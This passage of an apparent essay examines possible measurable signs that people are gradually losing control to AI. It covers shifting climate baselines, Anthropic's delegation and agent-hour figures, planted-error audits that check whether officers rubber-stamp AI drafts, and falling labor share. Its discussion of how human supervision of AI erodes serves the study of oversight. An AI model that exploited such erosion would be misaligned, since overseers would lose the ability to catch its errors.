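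An average can also stay flat because people move in opposite directions. In *Experience, Narratives, and Climate Change Beliefs*, Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024) linked American disasters to large election surveys. The same disaster made liberals more concerned about climate change and conservatives less concerned, widening the gap between them by 11 to 17 percent. They also found that liberal and conservative media gave conflicting accounts of climate change after disasters. These opposite reactions conflict with what Arias and Blair found after Ian, so the reaction may depend on the disaster or on what people hear about it.

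Political parties have mostly not reacted either. In *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties' Environmental Attention*, Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 260,000 press releases from European parties. Only Green parties, which already focused most on the environment, paid more attention to it after extreme weather.

### How strange weather becomes normal

*Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) used a long-running household survey in Britain and found that extreme heat raised concern about climate change by about 3 percent of its average level, an effect that faded within two to three months. Exposure that continued over several years seemed to lower concern, even though each new heatwave was further evidence of climate change.

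One possible reason is that people get used to the new weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion posts that Americans wrote on Twitter between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared the week's temperature with the local average for the same week in the 1980s. People posted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold, or when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But in counties that had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer found it worth mentioning. Heat seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise.

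The researchers inferred from this pattern that people judge what weather is normal by the weather of about two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to years two to four. This is a shifting baseline, in which people judge change against recent experience, so slow change comes to seem normal.

Suppose a town warms steadily by 0.3°C per decade, so that after 60 years it is 1.8°C warmer. If residents compare each summer with the average of the summers two to eight years earlier, they are comparing it with a period centered only five years back, when the town was 0.15°C cooler. Every summer will therefore seem 0.15°C warmer than normal, however hot the town becomes.

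Moore and colleagues did this calculation more carefully for the United States, using climate projections that assume very high emissions. Over the century, temperatures rise far above the 1981 to 2010 average. But they stay only slightly above the shifting baseline, and about a quarter of years seem cooler than expected.

People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures even though the temperatures still put them in a bad mood. To check whether people had simply adapted, the researchers scored the emotional tone of posts that had nothing to do with the weather. Extreme temperatures made the tone more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

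Twitter posts show what people think is worth mentioning, which isn't the same as what they believe about the climate. The study also covers less than three years in one country. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a slow change will become obvious just because it continues.

### A lake that no longer freezes

How people see a trend depends partly on how it is recorded. Princeton, New Jersey, has had few dramatic climate disasters, but a student there learned that Lake Carnegie had not frozen over for several years in a row and that long-term residents missed skating on it. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research that followed, describes how she and her colleagues began to wonder whether people learned something from the lake that they did not learn from a temperature record.

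The researchers tested the idea by showing each participant one graph about a fictional town. Some participants saw the town's winter temperatures over the years. Others saw either-or data, which showed only whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data with equally strong trends over time, then asked participants how much climate change had affected the town.

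People who saw the lake graph gave higher ratings than people who saw the temperature graph. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 799 participants, the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The lake group also thought that temperatures had risen more, although it had not seen any temperatures. The pattern held when the researchers used real temperature and lake records.

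In follow-up experiments with 398 people, the researchers asked whether participants noticed a sudden shift in the graph and, if so, in which year. People who saw either-or data were more likely to notice one, and they agreed more closely about when it had happened. For example, if a lake's chance of freezing falls evenly from 95 percent to 5 percent over 80 years, nearly all the early winters are marked "frozen" and nearly all the late ones "open". A viewer can easily find a border in the middle, though the climate never changed suddenly. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts. They acknowledge that people may also react more to the lake because it is easier to understand than an average temperature or because they care more about it.

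The researchers stress that they did not choose misleading data, because both graphs reflected equivalent trends. That defense is fair, but a viewer who concludes that the winters changed abruptly in a particular year has still learned something false. The experiments measured how large the impact seemed, and nobody knows whether that impression lasts or makes people more willing to act.

### Frightening pictures

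Photographs can reach people who would never look at a graph, and many campaigners have chosen frightening ones. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) report two studies of how people respond to images and icons of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but were generally poor at getting people personally engaged, probably because they made people feel helpless. Someone who sees a drowned city and can think of nothing useful to do may prefer to stop thinking about it.

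O'Neill's *Engaging with climate change imagery* (2017) examined how the polar bear and the hockey stick graph can put audiences off as well as draw them in. It also noted that most research on climate change in the media had looked only at the words, so researchers know less about how pictures affect people's views than about how weather affects them. The film of the starving bear had an enormous audience, but the size of the audience doesn't show that the film changed anyone's views.

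### Five tests for a visible sign

This record suggests five tests for any proposed sign of gradual disempowerment, though none of the researchers above proposed them as a set.

- **Attribution:** a stated method ties the sign to its cause, so that other people can check the connection. Studies of heatwaves have such a method and the film of the bear did not. At the imagined benefits office, a researcher would need a comparison case without AI.
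- **Validity:** the sign rises when people lose influence, and not merely when they use more AI. The number of claims the system handles could double while officers kept full control of the results. Wrongful refusals could even become rarer as the officers lost control, if the system made fewer mistakes than they had.
- **Visibility:** a person without training can notice the sign. Extreme weather does worse on this test than its reputation suggests, since the Swiss residents who had more of it did not perceive more of it. A frozen lake does better, because anyone can see whether people are skating.
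- **Identifiable harm:** people can see who has lost something and what they have lost. A claimant who cannot pay her rent after an unexplained refusal would meet this test. A fall in the average officer's authority would not.
- **Recurrence:** somebody can count the sign over time from a fixed starting point. Hurricane Ian changed opinion for less than six months, and memory supplies a baseline only a few years old. An officer who joined the benefits office in its sixth year would find nothing odd about refusals that nobody reads, unless she could look up how often her predecessors had overturned them.

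Attribution and validity matter most, because a sign that fails either can spread a false belief, and will spread it faster if it does well on the other three. The missing link between the starving bear and warming did so much damage because the bear was highly visible and plainly suffering.

Doing well on one test can also make it harder for evidence to pass another. Researchers can attribute heat deaths to climate change only as a total, so they can't identify which people died because of it. The lake graph is easy to read partly because it makes a gradual change look sudden.

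Even a sign that passed all five tests might persuade few people to support a policy. Scientists can use a published method to attribute heatwaves to climate change and can count them every summer, yet in the experiment in India, Britain and the United States, reading about that connection hardly changed what people wanted their governments to do.

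## Do rising rates of delegation to AI show a loss of human control?

The simplest candidate for a visible sign is the delegation rate, the share of tasks or decisions that people give to an AI system rather than handle themselves, with or without its help. At the imagined benefits office, this rate rose almost every year, and the office's own files would have shown it. No comparable files exist for a whole economy. The nearest substitute is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, analyzes how people use its products.

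### Counting delegation in conversations with Claude

For each report, Anthropic uses a classifier to sort a sample of conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), and in a feedback loop, the user does little more than ask for changes ("make it more casual"). The other three count as augmentation because the user stays involved by working through a task with Claude, asking it to check something, or learning from it.

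Anthropic counts use of Claude on its chat website separately from use through its API, which lets businesses and programmers build Claude into their own software. For example, a shop that has Claude answer customers' billing questions would use the API.

In the September 2025 report, 77 percent of business use through the API was automation. Automation still dominated the API in November, but by February 2026 it had "decreased sharply", according to the March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). In chat, Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen to 52 percent of conversations in November 2025, and it was 53 percent in February 2026.

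At face value, these figures suggest that delegation to AI stopped rising in late 2025. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented the January report, which was based on 2 million conversations, as evidence that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs.

But the shares don't measure how much people use Claude. A firm might have 100 conversations with Claude in one month, 50 of them automated, and 1,000 a year later, 500 of them automated. The automation share is 50 percent both times, although the firm now hands over ten times as many tasks. The shares also exclude work that people do without Claude.

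The shares can also change because the mix of users changes. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of chat conversations and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Many students were on winter break, new users were arriving with questions about sports results and home repairs, and programmers were moving their work from chat to the API. Any of these changes could shift the balance between automation and augmentation even if no one delegated more or less than before. By another measure in the March report, chat users gave Claude slightly more autonomy in February than in November, even though the share of augmentation also rose slightly.

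The fall in API automation is harder to interpret. Over the same three months, the share of API traffic devoted to automated sales outreach at least doubled, and so did the share devoted to monitoring markets and proposing trades. The overall fall may be due to the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which breaks a job into many small requests that the classifier labels as separate tasks. If that is right, the measured automation rate fell partly because programmers were handing over longer jobs.

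In June 2026 Anthropic switched from the seven-day samples it had used for earlier reports to sampling conversations every day. It also added a classifier for what each conversation produced, such as an email or an app. Anthropic compared its products by how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, taken together. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest came from differences in what they used the products to make. For a blog post or article, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt and left the rest to Claude. When Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on the same model, Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. So a product's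 design may affect how much people delegate, though people who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate.

The autonomy scale comes closer to measuring control because it concerns who makes the choices. It also shows a weakness in the older categories, which treat translating a document as a standard case of automation. Translation scores near the bottom for autonomy because the original text largely determines the answer. Someone who asks Claude for a hundred translations has delegated a lot of work but very few decisions.

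The change of method is a setback for anyone who wants a long record, though. Nobody can subtract 77 percent automation in the API from a gap of 0.37 points between two products, the way they can subtract the first reading on the Keeling curve from the latest. Anthropic had good reason to change its method, because a week of chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude. It also expects that classifying Claude's work "will remain a moving target", partly because AI systems may increasingly interact with one another in ways that people and simple classifiers cannot follow.

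Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring. It has an interest in showing that people find Claude useful, and perhaps that they work alongside it and aren't being replaced. It publishes data from the reports, and in a pilot it let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate usage. But its data cover only its own users, who are unusual. In the survey it published in June, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Among respondents whose answers it linked to usage data, only 12 percent were women.

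### Six hours of agent work for every human hour

Conversation logs rarely show what a user does with Claude's work afterwards, but a study inside one company can follow the work further. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026). The company had tripled in size over the year before the study, and its staff use AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, for everything from programming to scheduling. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Among research staff the ratio was 19 to 1, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

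The six-to-one ratio compares time, not output, and the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that three agents working for one hour count as three hours. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents did six-sevenths of the company's work. It also leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, as 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out.

Even the date when agents overtook people depends on what is counted. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it in March, and 腾讯科技 explains that the March total includes the fully autonomous agents. *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Guardian article, puts it in May.

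The study's estimates of reading time are more relevant to control. Wilmers and his co-authors calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words per minute and 0.75 words per token, the small chunk of text that a language model processes. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for four departments:

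| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Across the non-technical departments, the reading would take about half the working week. Engineers and researchers could not finish it even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. At the assumed speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words.

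Nobody can read all of that, but employees may not need to. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and a manager doesn't read every email her staff send. Agents also produce a lot of text that matters only while they are working. The estimates rule out control that depends on a person reading everything, but they don't measure how well other kinds of control work.

Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. It rose from 10 to 22 percent of their interactive sessions with Claude. Some are delegating this work too. Hochstein describes an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and cases where one agent reviews another's output. A person's control over the work then depends on an AI's judgment of which problems to show them.

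The best evidence that quality has held up comes from the company's code. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters went on to add much more code. Engineers deleted or reverted agents' code at the same rate as human code. This is encouraging, but the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Engineers also revert only the mistakes they notice, so if they had stopped looking closely, mistakes in agents' code could have become more common without raising the rate of deletions and reversions.

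Anthropic is an extreme case, and its motives are open to question. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers criticized the study's framing and its release shortly before an expected stock market listing. In an earlier staff study, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were in a "privileged position", with early access to new tools. Engineers in that study could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. That figure is a share of tasks, while the six-to-one ratio is based on hours, so the two can't be combined to show a trend either.

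Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. The interviews show how firms are adapting, but they don't measure a rate of delegation, and all 58 companies were Claude customers.

One figure from a public source is the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that show activity by coding agents. This share has more than doubled since late 2025, as Anthropic notes in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The increase shows that agents are spreading, but not how closely people supervise them. Microsoft researchers who studied 200,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, warned against equating what AI can do with what it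 has automated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*.

### Why delegating need not mean losing influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that even if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power that matters. A programmer who delegates all of her coding might finish five projects a year instead of one. She would have more influence than before, because she would still decide what each program is for, try it out and reject it if she didn't like the result.

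Delegation can also give people abilities they never had. According to 爱范儿, a salesperson at Anthropic spent three or four hours using AI to build a dashboard that combined several of his tools. He knew better than any engineer which customer information he needed to see together, but he couldn't have built the dashboard himself. Before AI, he would have had to persuade someone else to build it or go without.

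People in charge have always delegated. A minister who wrote every letter and decided every claim herself would run her department worse than one who left nearly everything to officials. A minister's power depends on whether officials carry out her policies, whether she would find out if they didn't, and whether she could replace them. The number of letters she leaves to them doesn't measure any of these things.

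Delegation also doesn't always increase with experience. In Anthropic's February sample, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to work through them with Claude. Their conversations also had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher, after adjustment for task, model and country. The year before, Anthropic had guessed that sophisticated users might automate more. These differences may arise partly because people who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the sample. Claude also rated the success of the conversations.

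Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control. They treat inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organizations to adopt those products as separate steps, and they expect the last to be slow. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. What Anthropic's interviewees said about reorganizing work fits this account.

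Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI: specifying what it should do, monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong. They think organizations can also use audits, access limits and automatic cutoffs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. On this view, high delegation rates are normal when machines are useful, and the growth of meta-work at Anthropic is a sign that people are moving into supervision, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

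Their argument is strongest where the organization that delegates also suffers from its mistakes. A company whose AI ruins its own product has a strong reason to keep supervising it. At the imagined benefits office, a wrongful refusal would mostly harm the claimant. Supervision is expensive, and it looks most wasteful when the system seems to be working well, as it did to the managers there. Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition makes the saving hard to turn down.

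So the disagreement is largely about whether the people who are supposed to be in control could still stop a bad decision, which is a factual question that delegation rates can't settle.

### Are the supervisors still checking?

An obvious test for loss of control is how often people override the AI. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions would be suspicious, but a low rate is ambiguous. People may change few decisions because the system makes few mistakes, or because they have stopped looking for mistakes.

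The time available for each decision limits how much checking is possible. An officer who approves 150 drafts in a working day of seven and a half hours has three minutes for each. If each file takes 15 minutes to read, she could have read at most 30, or one in five. Having plenty of time would not prove that she read any, so time per decision is better evidence that scrutiny was lacking than that it took place.

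The most direct check is to send people mistakes they should catch. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this as a test for rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI's output without a check that could lead to rejecting it. Airports do something similar when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

Suppose two benefits offices, at Hill Street and Harbor Road, each handle 10,000 claims a year. In both, an AI system drafts the decision on 9,000 claims, a delegation rate of 90 percent, and an officer has to approve each draft. Officers at each office overturn 162 of the drafts, an override rate of 1.8 percent, so the two offices look the same on paper.

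An auditor now adds 20 fictional claims to each office's queue. Each has a draft decision with a known error, such as income the system counted twice. The officers don't know which claims are fictional. At Hill Street they catch 18 of the 20 errors, and at Harbor Road they catch 2.

If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and officers never overturn a correct draft, the results also show how often each system is wrong:

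override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

error rate = override rate / share of errors caught

| | Hill Street | Harbor Road |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Estimated error rate of the AI | 1.8% / 0.9 = 2% | 1.8% / 0.1 = 18% |
| Wrong drafts in a year | 180 | 1,620 |
| Wrong drafts that officers approve | 18 | 1,458 |

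A test of twenty claims gives only rough estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of errors caught is about 68 to 99 percent at Hill Street and about 1 to 32 percent at Harbor Road. Twenty claims are enough to distinguish these two offices, but the auditor would need many more to distinguish an office that caught 18 errors from one that caught 15. The estimates of how often drafts are wrong are even less certain, because when the catch rate is low, a small change in it changes them a lot. If Harbor Road's officers caught 20 percent of errors instead of 10, its system would be wrong in 9 percent of cases instead of 18.

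A poor result at Harbor Road would not by itself show that AI was to blame, because its officers might have been just as careless when colleagues wrote the drafts. The auditor could test this by planting the same errors in drafts that appear to come from human colleagues, or by finding results from before the office adopted the system. If officers caught 15 of 20 errors in human drafts and 2 of 20 in the AI's, the auditor would have good evidence that they had come to trust the AI too much.

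Tests that use planted errors can miss other ways of losing control. One reader replied to *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that such tests mostly cover expected, easily defined failures. They also leave out institutional incentives. An officer may spot an error and stay silent because she fears liability, or she may report it correctly and wait months for anyone to act. An auditor would have to follow each planted error until somebody corrected the decision, and record how long that took.

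The test also doesn't measure how much say people have over the rules. Hill Street's officers could catch every departure from the eligibility rules even if the AI had written the rules and the minister had merely picked one of its three versions. To detect this, a researcher would have to look at where the options came from, or ask whether people can still get a particular result they want. In the same post's example, an artist who can realize a specific vision has power over the work, while someone who generates pictures with AI and keeps the best ones is closer to a curator.

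### Delegation and the five tests

Part of attribution is easy for a delegation rate, because usage logs show that an AI did the work, with no need to simulate a world without AI. But the logs don't show whether anyone lost influence as a result, so the rate is not a valid measure of disempowerment. It was 90 percent at both Hill Street and Harbor Road, and it rises in the same way for a programmer who is gaining power and an officer who is losing it.

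Anyone can understand a ratio of six to one, so the number is fairly visible once a journalist has reported it. Without the report, nobody outside the company would notice anything, whereas people in Princeton could see for themselves that the lake had not frozen. The ratio also doesn't show any harm, and in Anthropic's survey the people who automated most were also the most optimistic about their work. Whether the evidence recurs depends on companies, which keep changing their products and methods and could stop publishing at any time.

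The share of planted errors that people catch is a better sign of lost control. It falls when supervisors stop supervising, however much they delegate, and the comparison with human drafts offers a way to attribute the fall to AI. People need no training to understand "They caught 2 out of 20." The fictional claimants suffer no harm, but a bad result would give the auditor a reason to reopen real decisions and find some of the people whom Harbor Road had wrongly refused, and what they had lost.

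Repeating the test over the years would take some planning, since the planted errors would have to stay equally difficult while the officers and the AI system changed. An office would also need to start testing before it handed over much of its work. Field's photograph of Muir Glacier is useful because he took it while the ice was still there. Likewise, an office that first tests its officers in the eighth year will have no record of the errors they used to catch.

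## Does workers' falling share of income show people losing influence to AI?

Few offices have tested whether their staff still catch errors, but governments have published figures on pay for decades. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking one of these figures, workers' share of all income (the labor share). The official American figures go back a long way and are at or near their lowest on record, so the labor share is the candidate most like a temperature graph.

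Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. A second official measure of workers' share fell from 52.8 percent in the second quarter to 52.7 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both figures were record lows in a series that begins in 1947.

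### Two ways to count workers' income

Gross domestic income is all the income that people, companies and governments earn from production in a country. The 49.6 percent is the share that employers pay to employees. This measure covers the whole economy, including government. A self-employed plumber's earnings count toward the total but not toward the employees' share.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labor's share of income in nonfarm business, which is about 75 percent of the economy and leaves out government, nonprofits and farms. It includes the self-employed by assuming that each earns the average hourly pay of employees. If a self-employed plumber makes $120,000 in 2,000 hours and employees average $45 an hour, the bureau counts $90,000 as labor income and $30,000 as income from capital.

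The bureau's measure would exclude the imagined benefits office because it belongs to the government. In the broader measure, losing the officers' salaries would lower workers' share very slightly. The minister's loss of control over the eligibility rules would not change either measure.

Headlines about workers getting "half" suggest that owners of capital get the other half. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, break down each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026:

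| Type of income | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Employee benefits | 8.9 |
| After-tax profits, interest and rent | almost 17 |
| Income of the self-employed and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | almost 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Depreciation is the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, so it isn't income that anyone can spend. Tariffs count as taxes on imports, so a new tariff lowers the labor share even if owners of capital gain nothing. After removing depreciation and taxes, DiSalvo and York find that employees received 68.3 percent of what was left, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s. They conclude that the labor share rose and then fell back, and that today's level is not unprecedented.

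The objection to the "record low" headlines is fair, but the figures behind it also show a loss for workers. Income that clearly belongs to capital rose from about 13 percent of the net total in the late 1940s to 22.6 percent. Employees' share looks unchanged because the offsetting fall was in the share of the self-employed, many of them farmers, which went from about 18 percent to 9.1 percent. If the self-employed count as workers, labor's share of net income has fallen from about 87 to 77 percent.

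### Why the share can fall while pay rises

The economist Jared Bernstein gives a simple formula in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share*, on his newsletter econjared:

change in labor share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation and output per hour rose 2.4 percent, so the formula gives a 1.7 percent fall in workers' share of income. That is close to the 1.6 percent fall in the bureau's own series, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published it on FRED in November.

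An hour's pay bought slightly more than it had a year earlier, but the value of what workers produced grew faster. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is at most relative disempowerment.

### How much of the fall came before modern AI?

Statisticians revise labor share figures as better data arrive, so comparing figures published at different times can show a change that never happened. The newsletter Popular Information compared 63.9 percent for early 2000 with 52.8 percent for 2026, a fall of 11.1 points. But the older figure comes from a release of about 2017. At that time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share for late 2016 at 58.4 percent, while its current index implies only about 56 percent for 2017, so some of the apparent fall comes from revisions to the data.

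Two long series avoid the problem because each comes from a single vintage published in December 2025. One is employee compensation in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. The other is labor's share of costs in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, which is related to the bureau's headline measure.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 | Part of the fall that came by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation / gross domestic income | 56.6% | 53.0% | 51.9% | 3.6 of 4.7 points (77%) |
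| Labor's share of costs, private nonfarm business | 67.7% | 61.2% | 58.3% | 6.5 of 9.4 points (69%) |

By these figures, about 70 to 77 percent of the decline from 2000 to 2024 came before 2010, when no company had anything like today's AI systems. A third series, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, falls from 63.7 percent in 2000 to 58.6 percent in 2010 and then rises slightly by 2019.

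The size of the fall depends on the years compared. Employee compensation was only 55.0 percent of gross domestic income in 1997, so a graph starting that year would show a fall of 3.1 points by 2024, instead of the 4.7 points measured from 2000. The newest figure, 49.6 percent, is 7 points below the 2000 figure, and only about half of that fall had happened by 2010. This comparison mixes data vintages and sets one quarter against full years, but it suggests that the recent drop is too large to ignore.

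ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An economist looking for AI's effect on employees' share of income over the next two years could have found a small rise or a small fall, depending on when she downloaded the data. In the December 2025 version of the FRED series, the share rose from 51.7 percent in 2022 to 51.9 percent in 2024. By September 2026 statisticians had revised the series, and in the new version the share fell from 51.7 percent in 2022 to 51.4 percent in 2024 and 50.9 percent in 2025.

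### Rival explanations

Inflation accounts for part of the latest drop. In its September release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that hourly pay after inflation had fallen at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the second quarter. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, blamed rising oil prices. In the third quarter, pay rose faster than prices, but productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. AI could have contributed to that growth, but the release does not separate its effect from others.

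Two parts of the Federal Reserve give accounts of the years after the pandemic that seem to conflict. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, follows the labor share through each recession and recovery since 1979. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and did not recover. Its path since 2020 looks more like the pattern before 2000.

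The New York Fed researchers also split the fall into two parts. A country's labor share can drop because business moves from industries that rely heavily on people, such as healthcare, to industries that rely on machines, or because workers get a smaller share within each industry. Between 2019 and 2024, nearly all of the fall happened within industries, as in the two earlier downturns they examined. They see little evidence that this decline is a new phenomenon.

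They have shown that the fall follows a familiar pattern, but its cause could still be new. AI that replaced some workers in every industry would also lower workers' share of income within industries. Their industry data end in 2024, before the lowest readings.

In the Boston Fed brief *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, Garga and Olivei (2026) compare industries from 2019 to 2025 to test two possible causes of the decline, technological change and market power. Market power is the ability of a firm with few competitors to charge more than its costs would justify. Garga and Olivei find a role for technology and less evidence that market power grew independently, though they warn that new technology may have given some firms more market power. "Technology" in their brief covers much more than AI.

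The two Fed studies can both be right, like the two teams that disagreed about the 2010 Russian heatwave. The New York researchers asked whether the fall in workers' share of income was unusual, and the Boston researchers asked what had caused it.

Some of the decline comes from relabeling wages as profit. A dentist who owns her clinic might pay herself a salary of $300,000. If she reorganizes the clinic to lower her taxes, she might take $120,000 as salary and $180,000 as profit. The labor share falls, although she does the same work and earns the same total. Bernstein reports that Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, economists who study such businesses, attribute about a third of the decline to this relabeling.

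In *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Abhay Duggirala of Goldman Sachs reaches a similar estimate for a longer period. Duggirala attributes about 40 percent of a 7.5-point fall in workers' share of income since the 1990s to measurement, including relabeled pay, rising depreciation and the way statisticians count pay in company stock. He considers the other 4.5 points real and attributes them mostly to higher markups, automation and workers' weaker bargaining power.

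Joel Prakken, former chief US economist at S&P Global, looked for AI directly. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), he argues that a falling labor share would be the "surefire marker" that businesses had adopted AI agents. His reasoning starts from what firms do when machines get cheaper relative to workers:

capital income / labor income = (price of capital / wage) × (capital used / labor used)

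Take an economy where capital earns $40 for every $60 that labor earns, and let the relative price of capital halve. If firms respond by using twice as much capital per worker, the two changes cancel out and labor keeps 60 percent. Economists long treated that as the normal case. But AI agents can replace some workers almost completely, so firms may buy far more of them as they get cheaper. If firms used four times as much capital per worker, capital would earn $80 for every $60 of labor income, and the labor share would drop to 43 percent. (The example treats all capital as if it were AI, so it exaggerates the likely size of the effect.)

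Prakken then removed taxes on production and imports from the total, because customs duties had surged. With that correction, he found no decline between the arrival of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026. This is compatible with the decline Garga and Olivei found since the pandemic, because in the December 2025 vintage of the data, most of that decline came before ChatGPT, with employees' share falling from 53.3 percent in 2019 to 51.7 percent in 2022. But Prakken's data stop just before the two record lows of mid-2026. His marker is also less certain than he suggests, because inflation or a change in tax law can produce the same fall.

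Daco thinks a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment produced most of the productivity gains behind workers' low share of income. But he told Fortune that the share could fall below 50 percent if a few firms keep collecting the gains. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, also expects any savings from AI to go mainly to companies and shareholders.

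### The same decline in other countries

Garga and Olivei note that workers' share of income has fallen in both developed and developing economies. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, describes a similar decline in the European Union, where workers' share is generally about four percentage points higher than in the United States. A cause that many countries share, such as cheaper technology or global trade, fits this pattern better than American labor law or other American policy alone. National institutions may still explain why European workers keep a larger share.

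The international evidence also mostly predates generative AI. Researchers quoted by Conversable Economist (2018) attributed half of the global decline to technology, four years before ChatGPT. Some of the decline may also come from how the share is measured, because rising property values and the way self-employment is counted can lower a country's measured share even if no one's wages fall.

Comparing countries could eventually help show whether AI is reducing workers' share of income. If the share fell further in countries where firms adopted AI early than in countries with similar taxes and unions where firms adopted it late, the difference would be a rough estimate of AI's effect.

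### From income to influence

Workers have influence over an employer partly because they can stop working. A strike reduces the employer's output, and the possibility of one helps to raise wages even in years when nobody strikes. An employer whose AI can do the strikers' jobs can wait for them to give up. On this argument, a falling labor share is a symptom of lost bargaining power. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* likewise describes the labor share as a barometer of who has the upper hand.

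A falling share could also reduce workers' influence further. As more income becomes profit, a government can raise more of its money from companies and less from taxing wages, which gives it less reason to look after workers. Profits also go to fewer people than wages do. The richest tenth of American households own the vast majority of shares, as Lichtenberg notes, and they can spend some of the proceeds on politics.

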